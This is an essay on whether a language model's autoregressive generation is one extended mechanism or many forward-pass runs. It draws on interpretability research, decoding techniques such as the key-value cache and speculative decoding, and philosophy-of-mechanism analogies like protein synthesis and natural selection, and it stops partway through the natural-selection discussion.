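# Autoregressive generation: one extended mechanism or many runs of the same one

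## How a model writes text, and what it means to count mechanisms

Most large language models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by autoregressive generation. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, a small program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again on the longer text. A few paragraphs take several hundred rounds. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, also calls this way of modelling language "left-to-right" or "causal".

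This repetition raises the question of whether a model that works through a problem over several hundred tokens has used one long mechanism once or one short mechanism several hundred times. The answer affects where an explanation of the model's behaviour starts, where it stops and what it has to include. Answering the question requires some detail about the steps of generation and a definition of "mechanism" precise enough to count with.

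### From prompt to stopping point

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical weight set by training. Before the network processes a text, a program cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model then maps each token to a list of numbers, called its embedding. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that this list starts out generic and the layers refine it using the surrounding text. Attention, the operation that does the most to bring in context, mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the numbers for "it" to reflect that "it" refers to the class.

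After the final layer, the model converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from the tokens to this distribution. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a model given "To be or not to" might assign the highest probability to "be".

A distribution is not yet a word, and something outside the network has to choose. It can draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can simply take the most probable one. *EAGLE-Pangu* (2026), a paper on speeding up generation, sets out the two options, which in symbols are

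$$x_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \quad \text{or} \quad x_t = \arg\max_v \, p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$, and $v$ for any candidate token in the vocabulary.

The chosen token then goes on the end of the text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the whole procedure as an update rule. Let $S_0$ be the user's input. Then

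$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k),$$

where $\oplus$ means joining on at the end and $\mathcal{M}$ covers both the forward pass and the choice of a token. In words, the next context is the current context plus the token sampled from the model's output. Because sampling involves chance, the same text can lead to different tokens on different occasions, so $\mathcal{M}$ is not strictly a function of the text alone. Levy and colleagues get round this by counting the random seed, the number that fixes how the draw comes out, as part of the call. The weights are the same in every round. Only the text grows.

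According to Hugging Face's *Text generation*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, generation continues until it reaches a preset length or the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the text. This token comes from the model's own distribution, like any other token, while the user sets the length limit, which Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists among the settings for generation. An episode is everything the model generates from the prompt until one of these conditions holds.

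A single example will serve throughout. A model receives the prompt "347 × 86 =" and, before it answers, writes out its working, a chain of thought that it then reads as input:

347 × 80 = 27,760; 347 × 6 = 2,082; 29,842

For simplicity, we can treat every number, sign and semicolon as one token, though real vocabularies often split long numbers into pieces. The episode then takes fourteen forward passes. Five produce the first line of working, one a semicolon, five the second line, one another semicolon, one the answer, and one the end-of-sequence token. The fifth pass produces 27,760 and the thirteenth produces 29,842. Some passes are much easier than others. The second, for example, only has to produce a multiplication sign.

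Levy and colleagues use a cleaner example with the same structure. The Catalan numbers are a sequence that appears in counting problems, and each can be computed from those before it. Given 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, a function can multiply each number by its counterpart from the other end and add the products, which gives 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14 = 42. It appends 42 to the sequence and can then be called again. The sequence records only the result, not the multiplications and additions. Similarly, the model's working includes the 27,760 that the fifth pass produced, but doesn't show how the pass arrived at it.

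There is also a purely mathematical description of all this, and it is tempting to look for the answer there. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to any whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens, namely the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.9, the second 0.8 once the first is in place, and the third 0.5 once both are, the three-token text has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The chain rule of probability allows any distribution over sequences to be factored this way, whether the sequences are model outputs, letters that a person dictates, or shuffled cards. The equation therefore doesn't help us count mechanisms. It can't show that an episode is a single thing, as someone might argue from the one distribution over whole texts, or that it is a series, as someone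 might argue from the product of token probabilities.

The order of dependence is more informative. The thirteenth pass cannot begin until the sampler has chosen the twelfth token, because that token is part of its input. The steps of an episode therefore happen in a fixed order, however we define an episode. For the same reason, as *EAGLE-Pangu* notes, ordinary decoding needs $T$ forward steps to generate $T$ tokens, and adding parallel hardware does not remove the wait.

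### Causal masking and the key-value cache

People on different sides of the counting question appeal to two engineering details, both about attention. Attention is the only operation in the network that makes one token's numbers depend on another's, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out.

In each layer the model computes three vectors for every position in the text. The query encodes what information the position needs, the key what information it has on offer, and the value the content that it passes on. The model compares a position's query with the keys, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. *BeaconKV* (2026) gives the standard formula:

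$$O = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left( \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M \right) V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, $d$ is the length of the vectors, and softmax turns raw scores into weights. The causal mask $M$ leaves the scores for a position itself and earlier positions unchanged, but adds minus infinity to the scores for later positions, which softmax converts into weights of zero. Each position therefore uses information only from itself and earlier positions.

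The vectors at a position therefore never change once the model has computed them. When "2,082" appears in the working, the vectors at the position of "27,760" stay the same in every layer. The model can reconsider the earlier line in light of the later one only at new positions.

Since the earlier vectors are final, the software can store them in the key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains why the cache holds keys and values but no queries: to compute attention at the newest position, the model needs the keys and values of every position so far, but only the newest position's query. The cache covers every layer. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes each key and value as the position's hidden state at that layer (its current list of numbers) multiplied by a fixed table of weights.

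Generation with a cache has two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one forward pass and stores its keys and values. During decoding, each pass takes in one new token and adds one key and value per attention head in every layer. The number of passes therefore depends on how many tokens the model writes, not on the length of the prompt. In the multiplication example, the model processes the four prompt tokens in a single pass, which also produces the distribution for the first new token. By the thirteenth pass, the text is sixteen tokens long. The cache already holds keys and values for fifteen of them, so the model computes new ones only for the sixteenth, the second semicolon. Without a cache, it would have to compute them for all sixteen.

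The cache saves a lot of computation in long texts. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the computation needed for attention at each step grows with the square of the text's length if the model recomputes everything, but only in proportion to the length if it uses the cache. The cache takes up more memory as the text grows, and *BeaconKV* describes this growth as a major bottleneck in long reasoning tasks. Apart from rounding errors, an ordinary cache doesn't change the next-token distribution. The gain in speed doesn't settle whether the cache also makes the passes a single process.

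### What a mechanism is

Scientists often use the word "mechanism" but seldom define it. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a start or set-up condition to a finish or termination condition. This became one of the most cited definitions in the philosophy of science. Entities are the things involved, such as a neurotransmitter molecule and a receptor, and activities are what those things do, such as binding.

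Their worked example is the sodium channel in the membrane of a nerve cell. At the start, the channel's electrical charges are in a certain arrangement, the concentrations of sodium inside and outside the cell differ, and a change in voltage is spreading along the cell. The voltage change pushes on a charged, corkscrew-shaped part of the channel, which rotates and opens a pore. Another part of the protein folds into the pore and makes it selective for sodium. Sodium then flows into the cell, and the mechanism ends with more sodium and a higher voltage inside than before.

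Start and finish conditions matter here because Machamer and colleagues use them, together with entities, activities and functional roles, to tell one mechanism from another. They acknowledge that these conditions are simplified. The start may well be the product of earlier processes, which scientists treat as a static state. The finish is a privileged endpoint, perhaps only because it is the product somebody set out to understand.

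The definition therefore fits more than one thing in a language model. A forward pass starts with fixed weights and a text, and finishes with a distribution. An episode starts with the same weights, a prompt, a sampler and a stopping rule, and finishes when generation stops. The internal shape of either one doesn't rule it out, since Machamer and colleagues allow the stages of a mechanism to fork, join or form cycles. They also expect mechanisms to nest. The sodium channel's activation is a component of the mechanism that changes the cell's voltage, and that mechanism is a component of the one by which nerve cells signal to one another. A forward pass could likewise be both a mechanism and a component of a larger one. Showing that a unit satisfies the definition is therefore not enough to defend a particular count, because other units may satisfy it too.

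Machamer and colleagues limited their analysis to molecular biology and neurobiology, and left open whether it extends to cognition. Others have since applied it to neural networks. Millière and Buckner give the usual reading, in which the phenomenon is the network's behaviour on some task and the mechanism is the "circuit", the part of the network that causes this behaviour.

A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. Philosophers sometimes call this "Glennan's Law", after Stuart Glennan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) concludes from it that a thing belongs inside a mechanism if it is relevant to the phenomenon, and outside if it is not. How objective this makes the boundaries is disputed, but in the multiplication example, what belongs inside depends on the question. If someone asks why the model wrote 27,760 after the first equals sign,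 the second product is irrelevant, since the model had not written it yet. If someone asks how the model arrived at 29,842, both products may belong in the mechanism. And if the question is why the model split 86 into 80 and 6, the third pass, where it wrote 80, deserves more attention than the thirteenth.

To count mechanisms, we also need to distinguish a kind of mechanism from a run of it. The general way sodium channels open is a kind, and one channel opening now, from its start conditions to its end conditions, is a run. Machamer and colleagues draw much the same distinction between a "mechanism schema", an abstract description of a type of mechanism, and its instances. "How many mechanisms?" can therefore mean how many kinds or how many runs, and the answers can differ. If the forward pass is the unit, the multiplication contains fourteen runs of one kind.

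Whether the fourteen passes count as runs of the same mechanism depends on the level at which we describe them. All of them use the same weights and the same sequence of layers, so at that level they are alike. But the second pass produces a multiplication sign and the fifth produces a five-digit product, and different circuits inside the network may be responsible. At that finer level, the two passes could be runs of different kinds of mechanism. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that some philosophers of mechanism find a simple split between type and instance too crude because one can describe the same mechanism at many levels of abstraction.

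The fact that the same network performs all fourteen passes does not prove that they are fourteen separate runs, because a single run can use the same part repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a way of representing mechanisms in which the same entity appears repeatedly at different stages, doing either the same thing or different things.

The other quick argument is the opposite one, that an episode is too irregular to be a run of anything. With random sampling, a second episode from the same prompt might take a different route to the same sum, say 300 × 86 = 25,800 and 47 × 86 = 4,042, and a third might go wrong. Machamer and colleagues did require a mechanism to work in the same way always or for the most part, but the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests reading this as a claim about what would probably happen under identical conditions,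 which leaves room for chance. Later definitions drop the requirement so that they include mechanisms that work irregularly or only once, so an episode may still be a run even if it never recurs word for word.

### The question and four answers

When the model writes its two products and their sum, then, what has run, and how many times?

One answer is that each forward pass is a complete run that starts with a text and ends with a probability distribution over the next token. On this view, the multiplication contains fourteen runs, and earlier runs affect a later one only through the text it starts from.

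Another answer is to count the whole episode as one run, with the two products and the sum as stages that each do a distinct job and prepare the next.

A third possible answer is that generation is a cycle, like a nerve cell firing, recovering and firing again. The end of each round restores the conditions for the next, so the rounds are neither isolated runs nor stages leading to a single finish.

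Finally, one can treat generation as a loop between an agent and its environment. The model acts by writing text, which becomes part of its environment, and then responds to that text, much as a person does when working with pencil and paper.

Few authors ask whether generation is one extended mechanism or many runs of the same one, and fewer argue for an answer. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute what they do, the definitions researchers use tend to determine what counts as one mechanism. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit, as is common in the field, as a part of the network's computation that connects the inputs to the unembedding, the last step before the next-token probabilities. A circuit in this sense ends when the forward pass ends, so researchers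 who adopt the definition take the pass as their unit. They usually have good practical reasons for this, and they don't claim that longer mechanisms do not exist.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish a language model, which returns a probability distribution over next tokens, from a language model system, which uses the model to produce something useful, such as a finished text. Adding a sampler to the model is enough to make a system. They define mechanistic interpretability as explaining models, but regard this focus as a historical accident, since one could imagine mechanistic explanations of systems too. They also see a drawback in it: "Though models may think, only systems behave". By that standard, a system produces a finished answer such as 29,842. Hugging Face's library documentation draws a similar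 distinction in *Generation with LLMs*, where generating a sentence takes something more elaborate than calling the model once. But the distinction doesn't settle how to count mechanisms, since someone could accept it and still describe the system's work as one run, fourteen runs, or a cycle.

Other work also comes close to this question without addressing it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that no single division of a network into parts is the correct one, and that the best division depends on what researchers want to explain or control. They discuss divisions into parts such as neurons, attention heads and more abstract features. The question of how to divide a network arises even if the network runs only once. Levy and colleagues do consider the repetition. They describe "stateless" computation cycles and want interpretability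 methods to take several cycles into account, but their subject is what the written tokens do for the model, and by "cycle" they mean little more than "round".

Attributing one of the four answers to these authors therefore often means inferring it from a working definition or a choice of words, which is weaker evidence of a view than an argument would be.

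## The view that each forward pass is a complete run

On the simplest count, the multiplication contains fourteen runs of one mechanism, one for each forward pass. Interpretability researchers come close to this view in what they choose to explain, and Levy and colleagues come close to it when they describe generation as the repeated use of a stateless function.

### Why the forward pass looks like the natural unit

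A forward pass has a clear end, because once the network has produced its next-token distribution, nothing more happens inside it until outside software supplies another token. The end of an episode is more arbitrary. If a user raises the length limit, the episode may get longer even though the network hasn't changed.

The forward pass is also regular. Given the same text, the network returns the same distribution every time, apart from rounding errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic functions and point out that experiments on them are perfectly reproducible. All the chance in generation comes from the sampler. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to the "causal mechanism", a function governed by "lawlike regularities" that turns causes into effects. A forward pass fits this idea more neatly than an episode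 does, because one prompt can lead to many texts, though most philosophers of mechanism now leave room for chance.

A single forward pass can have several stages, so it is complex enough to be called a mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They traced this prediction back through the network's features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". These steps all happen within one pass, before the model writes a word.

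Explanations this detailed are still hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their method relies on a replacement model that only approximates the original. But the best-developed explanations of language models are mostly of single predictions, which is a good practical reason to start with the forward pass.

### Explaining the model and explaining the system

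Ayonrinde and Jaburi include a focus on the network itself in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which says that explanations in the field must be model-level, ontic (about things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation considers the neural network in isolation and explains why it produces the next-token distribution it does. A system-level explanation covers the performance of the whole system, including the sampler and the loop. One of their examples of a system-level explanation is reading a chain of thought to explain how a system performs.

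Explaining the distribution a pass produces may not fully explain the answer the user receives. Suppose the thirteenth pass gives 29,842 a probability of 0.9, but the sampler draws 29,852. The model-level explanation of the distribution is the same whichever number is drawn, but explaining why the user received a wrong answer also requires mentioning the draw.

The definition doesn't rule out explaining longer stretches of generation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi see room for a new field that explains systems. They consider the focus on models a historical accident, and the history that Saphra and Wiegreffe tell supports this view. The researcher Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most such work concerned image classification, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels. An image classifier typically gives its whole answer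 in one pass, so explaining it doesn't require deciding how to treat repeated passes. Olah's line of research turned to language models in 2021, and the habit of explaining one pass may have carried over.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede more than it may seem when they say that "only systems behave", since people usually want to explain behaviour. They expect model-level explanations to be insufficient for systems that loop while in use. They seem to have elaborate loops in mind, but plain autoregressive generation is also a loop.

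### State over Tokens

A stronger argument for separate runs comes from what a pass leaves behind. Levy and colleagues treat the model as a pure function, whose output depends only on its input. Between one call and the next, they argue, the tokens are the only thing that carries information. The internal states could be rebuilt from the tokens each time, exactly as they were, and the key-value cache merely saves the work of doing so. (Experiments that alter cached activations bear on how much this claim establishes.)

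Their analogy is a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down intermediate results, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would also do calculations in their head without writing them down.

The same point applies to a function that generates the Catalan numbers, not just to a person. To append 42 to 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the function needs only the sequence, not a memory of having produced it. Levy and colleagues also imagine a function that computes two numbers per call but writes down only the second. It recomputes the missing numbers when it needs them, and reaches the sixth Catalan number in three calls instead of the original function's six. Another function adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten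 from everything it reads, so its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. An observer could not work out either procedure from the record alone.

This gives considerable support to the view that each pass is a complete run, because if every call starts from nothing but a text, no call continues the one before. But Levy and colleagues write that the tokens allow a process to persist across cycles, which sounds like one process with many parts rather than a set of separate processes. They also stress that the network's depth limits how much computation a cycle can do, so some problems need more than one cycle. The whiteboard example is similarly ambiguous, because each ten-second interval is self-contained, yet anyone describing what happened in the room would say that somebody solved a problem.

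### The objection from counting passes

The number of forward passes can change while the text stays the same. This is a problem for the view that each pass is a run, because on that view we should be able to count runs by counting passes.

If a prompt has 100 tokens and a length limit stops generation after five new ones, ordinary decoding takes five forward passes. The first pass processes the prompt and produces the first new token.

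Speculative decoding may need fewer passes of the large model than the number of tokens generated. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) use a small, fast model to draft several tokens ahead. Suppose it drafts four. The large model then processes the prompt and the drafted tokens together in one pass, which gives its own distribution for each drafted position and for the position after them. The software applies a rule to decide which drafted tokens to keep. If it keeps all four, it draws a fifth token from the last distribution, and the large model has needed one pass for five tokens. If it rejects the first, the pass still yields a replacement, so five tokens never need more than five passes of the large model.

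The checking rule leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Let $p(x)$ be the large model's probability for a token and $q(x)$ the small model's. The software keeps a guess $x$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

and after a rejection it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the large model 0.6 and 0.4. The small model proposes A 80% of the time and the rule keeps three quarters of these proposals, so A appears 60% of the time. The rejected 20% all become B. Together with the 20% in which the small model proposed B, that makes 40%, as the large model requires.

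How many passes this saves depends on how often the guesses survive. If each has the same independent chance $\alpha$ of acceptance and the small model makes $\gamma$ guesses, Leviathan and colleagues show that a pass of the large model yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 0.8, this is about 3.4. In one of their examples, a model produced a 38-token sentence about the Nikkei share index in nine passes.

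If we feed the finished text of 105 tokens back to the model as a prompt, a single pass processes all of it. At the first 104 positions, the activations match those computed during generation, apart from rounding errors. (Ordinary decoding never processed the 105th token, since generation stopped once the sampler had chosen it.) *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forward pass returns a list of scores for every position in its input. This pass therefore also returns the five distributions from which the sampler drew.

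Causal masking makes this possible. No layer lets a position use information from later positions, so the activations at position 50 depend only on the first 50 tokens, whether the later tokens are added afterwards or present from the start. Without the mask, position 50 could use information from position 51, and reprocessing the text after adding that token would generally give different activations.

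Re-reading differs from generating because the tokens already exist and the pass does not choose them. But the same activations can be computed in five passes or in one, and it would be strange if the explanation of why the model favoured a particular token depended on how the software scheduled the computation.

### Counting prefixes

A defender of the view can reasonably reply that a run is the mapping from a prefix, the text up to some point, to a distribution over what comes next, and not a burst of work by the hardware. Machine learning papers often describe models this way. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026), for example, the main body of the network maps each prefix to a hidden state, and an output layer turns this into next-token probabilities. On this definition, the five new tokens take five runs, however many passes the software uses. Re-reading repeats those five runs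 and a hundred others for the remaining prefixes.

Leviathan and colleagues use both ways of counting. They describe a step of their method as one run of the large model when they calculate how long it takes, and as $\gamma + 1$ parallel runs when they count arithmetic operations.

Some of these runs are odd because they process continuations that the final text does not contain. Suppose the checking rule keeps the first of four guesses and rejects the second. The software then has two usable tokens and discards the large model's other three distributions. Each of those three runs still maps a prefix to a distribution, so each counts as complete. To get one run per token, the defender has to count only the runs on prefixes of the text that the software kept.

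A more important drawback of this definition is that the runs overlap. Mapping the first 104 tokens to a distribution includes nearly all the computation in mapping the first 103, and with a cache, the computer does the shared work once. So the runs no longer form a series in which each begins only after the last has ended.

This may be an acceptable drawback, because explanations of single tokens already cross the boundaries between passes. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line in "rabbit". They traced that word back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In ordinary decoding, the activity at the line break comes from an earlier pass than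 the one that produces "rabbit", so the explanation spans several passes. It still fits inside a single mapping from prefix to distribution.

Multi-token prediction is a further test of the definition because the model proposes several tokens from one pass. *AdaMTP* (2026) describes models with extra output layers, each of which predicts a token further ahead from the same internal representation. The model then checks the proposed tokens in a single pass. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) describes a method that adds placeholder tokens to the input, without changing the weights, and takes the proposed tokens from the model's predictions at those positions. The software checks these tokens against the model's ordinary next-token distribution, so the mapping from prefix to distribution still determines what the model writes.

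Kirchenbauer and colleagues retrain an ordinary model to write blocks of tokens without the check. The software keeps a longer block only when the model's confidence in it is high. In one answer to a school mathematics problem, the blocks ranged from one to seven tokens and averaged 3.04. The retrained models write more than three times as fast and lose less than 5% in accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems.

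Generating text in blocks is difficult because later words depend on earlier ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues imagine a model trained on two sentences, one about a zookeeper feeding bamboo to a panda and the other about the zookeeper feeding meat to a lion. If the model picks the animal and the food independently, it will get the pairing wrong half the time. They address this by training the model against a teacher that scores each block as a whole. But the retrained model still doesn't compute a distribution for the second token of a block given the first token it chose. Each run maps a prefix to a block, and most of the tokens in their example have no run of their own.

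*Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) goes further, with a method that generates several tokens in one call and allows any dependency between them. It concludes that the sequential bottleneck in these models "is not inherent". A defender of this view can reply that a run maps a prefix to whatever a given network outputs. This seems right, but it means that "one run per token" describes ordinary language models, not text generation in general.

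### Whether fourteen explanations add up to one

If we had a perfect explanation of each of the fourteen steps in the multiplication, would we know how the model arrived at 29,842?

The thirteenth step alone does not fully explain the answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses separate circuits in addition problems for the final digit and the rough size of the sum. If something similar happens here, one circuit combines the 0 of 27,760 and the 2 of 2,082 into a final 2, while another puts the answer near 30,000. That would explain the addition well, but the user asked for a multiplication. Saphra and Wiegreffe, citing research in psychology, note that human explanations tend to capture only the mechanisms immediately responsible for an outcome. Here, such an explanation would leave out how the model computed the two products.

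The obvious remedy is to add the third step, which generated the 80, and the fifth and eleventh, which generated the two products. This is consistent with the view, because Machamer and colleagues allow the start of a mechanism to be the result of earlier processes. A defender can therefore explain the start of one run by citing the runs before it.

There is still a gap between the explanation of one forward pass and the next, because each ends with a distribution over tokens and the next begins with a token already in place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal-mechanistic explanation to give a continuous chain from cause to effect. To fill the gaps, we need to include the sampler's choices and the rule that appends each token to the text, neither of which is part of the model. The combined explanation is therefore an explanation of the whole system, with explanations of the model as parts.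 This adds very little if the sampler always takes the most probable token, but if it draws at random, the explanation has to include a series of chance events.

Even without gaps, the account might explain only why this particular text appeared. If the fifth step had produced 27,670 by mistake, we couldn't necessarily tell from an explanation of what the model did with the right number whether it would have gone on to 29,752 or corrected the mistake. Current explanations are often this narrow. The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues, which map how features influence one another on the way to an output, apply to one prompt at a time and take the attention patterns on that prompt as fixed. The defender needs explanations that cover a range of prefixes. Those are harder to find, but they would still explain single steps.

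The model might also have reached 29,842 by another route, such as 300 × 86 plus 47 × 86. If most other routes lead to the same answer, splitting 86 into 80 and 6 explains the written working better than it explains the answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is inadequate for understanding causal influence, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. They use resampling, letting the model continue from a chosen point many times to see what difference that point makes. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues compare a reasoning model's chain of thought to the activations in a forward pass, and propose analysing it sentence by sentence.

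In principle, someone who explains single steps can accommodate all of this, because a complete account of the mapping from prefixes to distributions would determine the probability of every route the text could take. But there are far too many routes to compute them all. Macar and colleagues call a full specification of the distribution intractable, and sample from it instead.

Explaining each step separately leaves open how the steps fit together. *GraphGhost* (2025) argues that existing methods explain individual predictions, whereas reasoning arises from structured interactions among many tokens. It combines the dependencies behind each token in a whole chain of reasoning into one graph. For 2 + 2 × 4, the combined graph shows that one "2" token is used in both "2 × 4" and "2 + 8", which a graph of a single prediction could leave out.

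In our multiplication, the corresponding fact is that 347 × 86 equals 347 × 80 plus 347 × 6. This fact is why two products and a sum give the right answer, but the steps that compute them don't have to represent it. The model might already represent the whole plan at the third step, where it writes 80, much as it represented "rabbit" at the line break. If so, an explanation of that one step would include the plan. Otherwise, we have to add an account of how the results of the fourteen steps combine, and that account explains the multiplication as a whole.

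## The view that a whole episode is one mechanism with stages

An account of how the two products and the sum combine describes the whole episode. Someone who thinks such an account is the real explanation can say that the model ran one long mechanism once, from the prompt to the end-of-sequence token, and that all fourteen passes were part of that run.

Nobody seems to have explicitly defended this view for language models. Most of the case for it has to come from philosophers' work on mechanisms in other fields, especially biology, where a single mechanism may repeat the same step hundreds of times.

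### Why the answer belongs to the episode

People usually want an explanation of an answer, a decision or a plan that the model carried out. Since the phenomenon being explained determines the boundaries of its mechanism, the mechanism behind an answer reached through intermediate steps should include those steps, provided the model uses them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, Carl Craver and Lindley Darden distinguish between mechanisms that produce a phenomenon, underlie it or maintain it. The mechanism of working memory underlies a capacity, and the mechanisms that regulate body temperature maintain a state. A mechanism produces its phenomenon when a causal sequence ends in some product, as when an infection leads to symptoms. A multiplication that ends in a number fits this description well.

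The multiplication has three stages, the two products and the sum, though it takes fourteen passes. The pass that writes a multiplication sign, for example, has no separate role at this level. Both products prepare the sum, rather than the first preparing the second, and Machamer and colleagues allow stages to join in this way. The view therefore avoids the trouble with counting passes. Speculative decoding might cut the fourteen passes to five or six, but the text would still contain two products and a sum.

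A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. The Stanford entry describes a test for this from the philosopher William Wimsatt. In a mere aggregate, we can rearrange the parts or swap them for one another without changing the whole, and removing one part changes the whole only in proportion. The weight of a pile of sand is an example. In the multiplication, we can swap the two products, but we can't move the sum to the front because it needs them as inputs.

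Some episodes pass the test less easily. If a user asks for the names of ten fruits, the order hardly matters, and dropping one name leaves nine. If a user asks for a product and a poem, the model may write both in one episode although neither depends much on the other. Even in the multiplication, the fourteenth pass, which ends the text, doesn't help explain why the answer is 29,842. So the view is strongest for episodes whose parts build on one another towards a single result, and "from the prompt to the end-of-sequence token" only roughly marks where the mechanism begins and ends.

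### Protein synthesis

Protein synthesis is a good precedent for one mechanism with a repeated step. A cell builds a protein by joining amino acids into a chain. A large molecular complex called the ribosome reads their order from messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, three letters at a time. Each group of three letters, called a codon, specifies either an amino acid or the end of the chain.

The process begins when the ribosome assembles on the messenger RNA at a start codon. During elongation, a carrier molecule brings the amino acid that matches the next codon, the ribosome joins the growing chain to it, and the ribosome moves along by one codon. The ribosome repeats these steps for every amino acid, often several hundred times. When it reaches a stop codon, which no carrier fits, a protein called a release factor binds there and the finished chain comes free.

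Mechanists treat all of this as one mechanism. The Stanford entry uses protein synthesis as a standard example and notes that Darden often identifies the phenomenon with the end state, the protein. Havstad (2011), in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, discusses gene expression, the longer process that starts with copying the gene. She describes its mechanism as relatively uniform and lists only two activities, transcription (making the copy) and translation (reading it), so translation counts as one activity however many amino acids it adds.

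Biologists can still study a single round of elongation as a mechanism in its own right. Mechanisms can nest, so someone who views the whole episode as one mechanism can treat a forward pass the same way and accept nearly everything researchers say about single passes.

The comparison also helps answer the objection that an episode ends wherever the user sets the length limit. A ribosome sometimes stalls or falls off before it reaches a stop codon. Biologists treat this as failed or interrupted synthesis, not as evidence that the usual end point is arbitrary. An episode that hits its length limit halfway through the second product looks like the same kind of case.

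But the ribosome reads a fixed template, whereas a language model reads its own output. If the ribosome inserts the wrong amino acid at position 50, codon 51 still determines what goes in position 51. If the model wrongly writes 27,670 for the first product, every later pass has that mistake in its input. The stop codon is also in place before synthesis begins, while the model has to produce its own stop signal. Someone with a table of the genetic code could translate the codons in any order, because each one specifies the same amino acid regardless of what is already in the chain. (The growing chain does affect the ribosome in a few known cases, by stalling it.) In a sampled episode, nobody could work out the thirteenth token without the twelve before it.

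This difference is also a reason to treat an episode as one mechanism, since its steps depend on one another more than the steps of elongation do. But because protein synthesis follows a template, the same messenger RNA yields the same protein nearly every time, while the same prompt can yield different text.

### The dispute over natural selection

Natural selection is a closer match on this point, because each generation leaves behind the population on which selection acts next. Pérez-González and Luque, in *Evolutionary Causes as Mechanisms*, give a simple textbook model. Let $p$ be the frequency of one version of a gene in a population. Its expected change over a generation is

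$$\Delta p = p \left( \frac{w^* - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}} \right),$$

where $w^*$ is the average fitness that goes with this version and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of the whole population. Suppose half the genes are of this version, with a fitness of 1.1 against 1.0 for the alternative. The population average is then 1.05, and the frequency rises from 0.5 to about 0.524. In the next generation the same rule starts from 0.524 and gives about 0.548. Text generation has the same form, since the model applies an unchanging rule to a text that the rule itself has lengthened.

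Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether natural selection is a mechanism. Skipper and Millstein (2004), in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, concluded that neither of the two leading definitions captures it. One came from Machamer and colleagues, and the other from Stuart Glennan, who defined a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the stable, lawlike interactions of its parts. Havstad reports that Skipper and Millstein found three problems, which did not include repetition over generations: selection lacks the right kind of organisation, its stages don't lead into one another as the definitions require, and it isn't regular enough. They still thought that the mechanistic approach could accommodate selection.

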